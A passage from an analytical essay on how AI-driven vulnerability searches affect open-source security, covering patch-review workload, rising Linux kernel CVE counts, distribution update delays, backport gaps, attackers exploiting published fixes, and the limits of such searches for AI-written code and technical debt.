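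OpenAI's draft patches save the maintainers some work, but people still have to read them. As described earlier, a fifth of the AI-written fixes that passed one benchmark's tests failed stronger ones. If reviewing a kernel patch takes two hours, the 948 patches would need 1,896 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. The kernel has many maintainers to share this work, and OpenAI reports that they are moving quickly. A project like XZ Utils, with one tired volunteer, could not handle that many patches. Some packages have no maintainer at all, and *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists finding someone who can publish a fix among the jobs still left to each user of a package.

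### From a repair to the user's machine

The number of kernel fixes to deliver has grown. Each release fixed an average of about 500 CVE entries from version 6.9 to 6.19, around 1,000 from version 7.0, and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. TechSpot attributes most of the bugs in recent releases to AI tools.

These totals look worse than they are because the kernel's developers assign their own CVE numbers and give one to almost any bug that can affect a running system. But they began doing so in February 2024, before version 6.9 came out, so this practice can't explain why the number has tripled since. The vast majority of the entries are low-priority or concern obsolete code. The maintainers dealt with some of those by deleting a batch of old drivers and all support for ISDN, a kind of digital telephone line.

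Most people get the kernel from a distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu, which has to prepare and test its own updates. One Debian update in September 2026 listed 1,313 CVE entries, though some concerned older kernel versions, according to Pixel Magazine's *Debian 13 soma 1.313 falhas no kernel e obriga a atualizar já* (2026). Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now releases kernel updates every two weeks. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes Canonical's plan to offer a workaround, where a safe one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public.

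Some fixes never reach users. Developers usually fix a flaw first in the main version of a program, where they do new work, and then have to copy the fix into each released version they still support. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses cases where developers did not copy the fix, which the researcher Roi Nisimi calls backport gaps. Most studies of defect lifetimes measure only until the fix enters the main version, so they would count such a defect as fixed while people using the unfixed releases still had it.

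Users also delay installing updates, sometimes for good reason. In May 2026 a contributor to Nx, a tool for building software, installed a malicious package published 77 minutes earlier. Nx had set its package manager to ignore packages less than seven days old, but the version it used was too old to support the setting. Nesbitt describes the case as a failure to check that a safeguard worked. A seven-day wait would have blocked the malicious package, but unless the rule makes exceptions, it also delays genuine security fixes by a week.

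These delays limit the benefit of faster discovery. Suppose a vulnerability used to stay hidden for 48 months, and the repair took another 6 months to reach users. If AI reduces the first period to 3 months and the second stays the same, the total falls from 54 months to 9, but 6 of those 9 months come after discovery, when more people know about the flaw.

### Attackers can search too

Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw it repairs. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes fixing a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the OCaml language, that could let a request reach files outside the intended folder. Minutes after he opened the pull request with the fix, his own web server logged attempts to exploit that flaw. He also found that his AI agents could rediscover it from a rough idea of what it concerned.

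Maintainers have traditionally prepared a fix in private, warned the most affected users and only then announced it. If a hint is enough to find the flaw, this practice gives defenders much less time than it used to. A two-week update cycle is fast by past standards but slow if attackers can find the flaw in minutes. Backport gaps are worse, because the fix can be public for months while the released version stays vulnerable. Bressers notes that looking for such gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy, which is true for attackers too.

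Searching also takes less skill than before. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a working demonstration in the morning. Anthropic responded by limiting access to the model, through Project Glasswing, to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In October 2026 it widened its access programme for security professionals, with three tiers and newer models. These restrictions give defenders more time, but only until other companies' models catch up. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has since helped to find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects.

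Glasswing's budget was up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. That split looks lopsided if maintainers' time is the main limit, although the credits can pay for writing fixes as well as finding flaws.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. People had similar fears about fuzzers, which did help attackers find flaws but are now an important part of how projects protect themselves. Defenders also have the advantage of being able to search code before anyone else sees it. OpenAI offers a tool that can scan a whole codebase or a single commit, so a team can check each change before release. Other tests have also become easier to prepare. According to OpenAI, engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used one of its models to set up a fuzzing laboratory in less than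 a day, a job they estimate would normally take several weeks.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* is less optimistic about the near future, warning that groups of agents could exploit weaknesses long before defenders who rely on human work can find and patch them. OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own systems. The company sells security tools, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the threat as urgent, but the cohttp case supports the point about speed.

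Whether users benefit from a search for old defects probably depends on who maintains the software. The Linux kernel has many maintainers, companies that pay for searches, and distributions that deliver the fixes, so its users should be safer once the backlog clears. Searching for defects does not help users of a router whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, because nobody can deliver the fix. It may even make the router less safe if it contains open-source code whose flaws are now public.

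Private code is harder to judge. Attackers usually can't read a company's internal programs, but the company has to arrange its own search. Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, searched its code with advanced models, and *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the search worked best when human experts and agents worked together. Many smaller companies have no such experts. Selling a program without its source code doesn't keep it safe from attackers either, because Mythos Preview could also find flaws in such software.

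### What these searches don't look for

Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors because important systems still contain a great deal of C and C++, the easy bugs in them are mostly gone, and the researchers had experience with the kind that remain. Memory errors are also easy to confirm, since AddressSanitizer stops the program when one occurs. All 112 bugs that Anthropic reported in Firefox, using an earlier model, were real. OpenAI's test, whether an ordinary account could gain full control of the machine, was equally clear.

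Models can also find security flaws that are not memory errors, such as the one in cohttp. But a search works best when a program can check whether the agent has succeeded, and many latent defects can't be checked that way. An agent looking for vulnerabilities would have little reason to mention the shop's duplicate order labels unless somebody had told it that labels must never repeat.

These searches look for vulnerabilities, so they are even less suited to finding technical debt. A function with 92 paths through it isn't a vulnerability, and neither is a nightly script that renames duplicate orders. The number of reports may add to the debt, since a maintainer who gets ten a day will be tempted to make the smallest change that stops each problem. Deleting old kernel drivers reduced the debt by removing code that somebody would otherwise have had to maintain.

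### Old stock and new code

People wrote the code containing the 1998 and 2003 bugs long before language models could program, so those discoveries don't show how well the same methods work on AI-written code. There is reason to expect good results, because agents recognised most of their own memory errors when researchers asked them to review their code, and a team can scan a new commit immediately. But LSCBench found that models do worst when a program has to withhold certain data or refuse certain requests, and those flaws are much harder to confirm automatically than a crash.

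The amount of new code also matters. A program that gains 100 vulnerabilities a year, each lasting four years on average, contains about 400 at any time. If AI searches cut the average lifetime to one year, the number falls to about 100. But if developers also use AI to write four times as much code of the same quality, the program gains 400 vulnerabilities a year and still contains about 400. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), which draws on a Linux Foundation report, says AI coding tools are increasing security debt and the work of keeping components up to date.

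Any improvement will be slow to appear in lifetime statistics. If lifetimes in the same example follow an exponential distribution, the 400 vulnerabilities present on a given day are four years old on average. A search that finds 300 of them at once makes the program much safer, but the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed that year stays at about four years. It could even rise if the models find old and difficult bugs that everybody else missed. The average would fall only once most of the remaining bugs were new.
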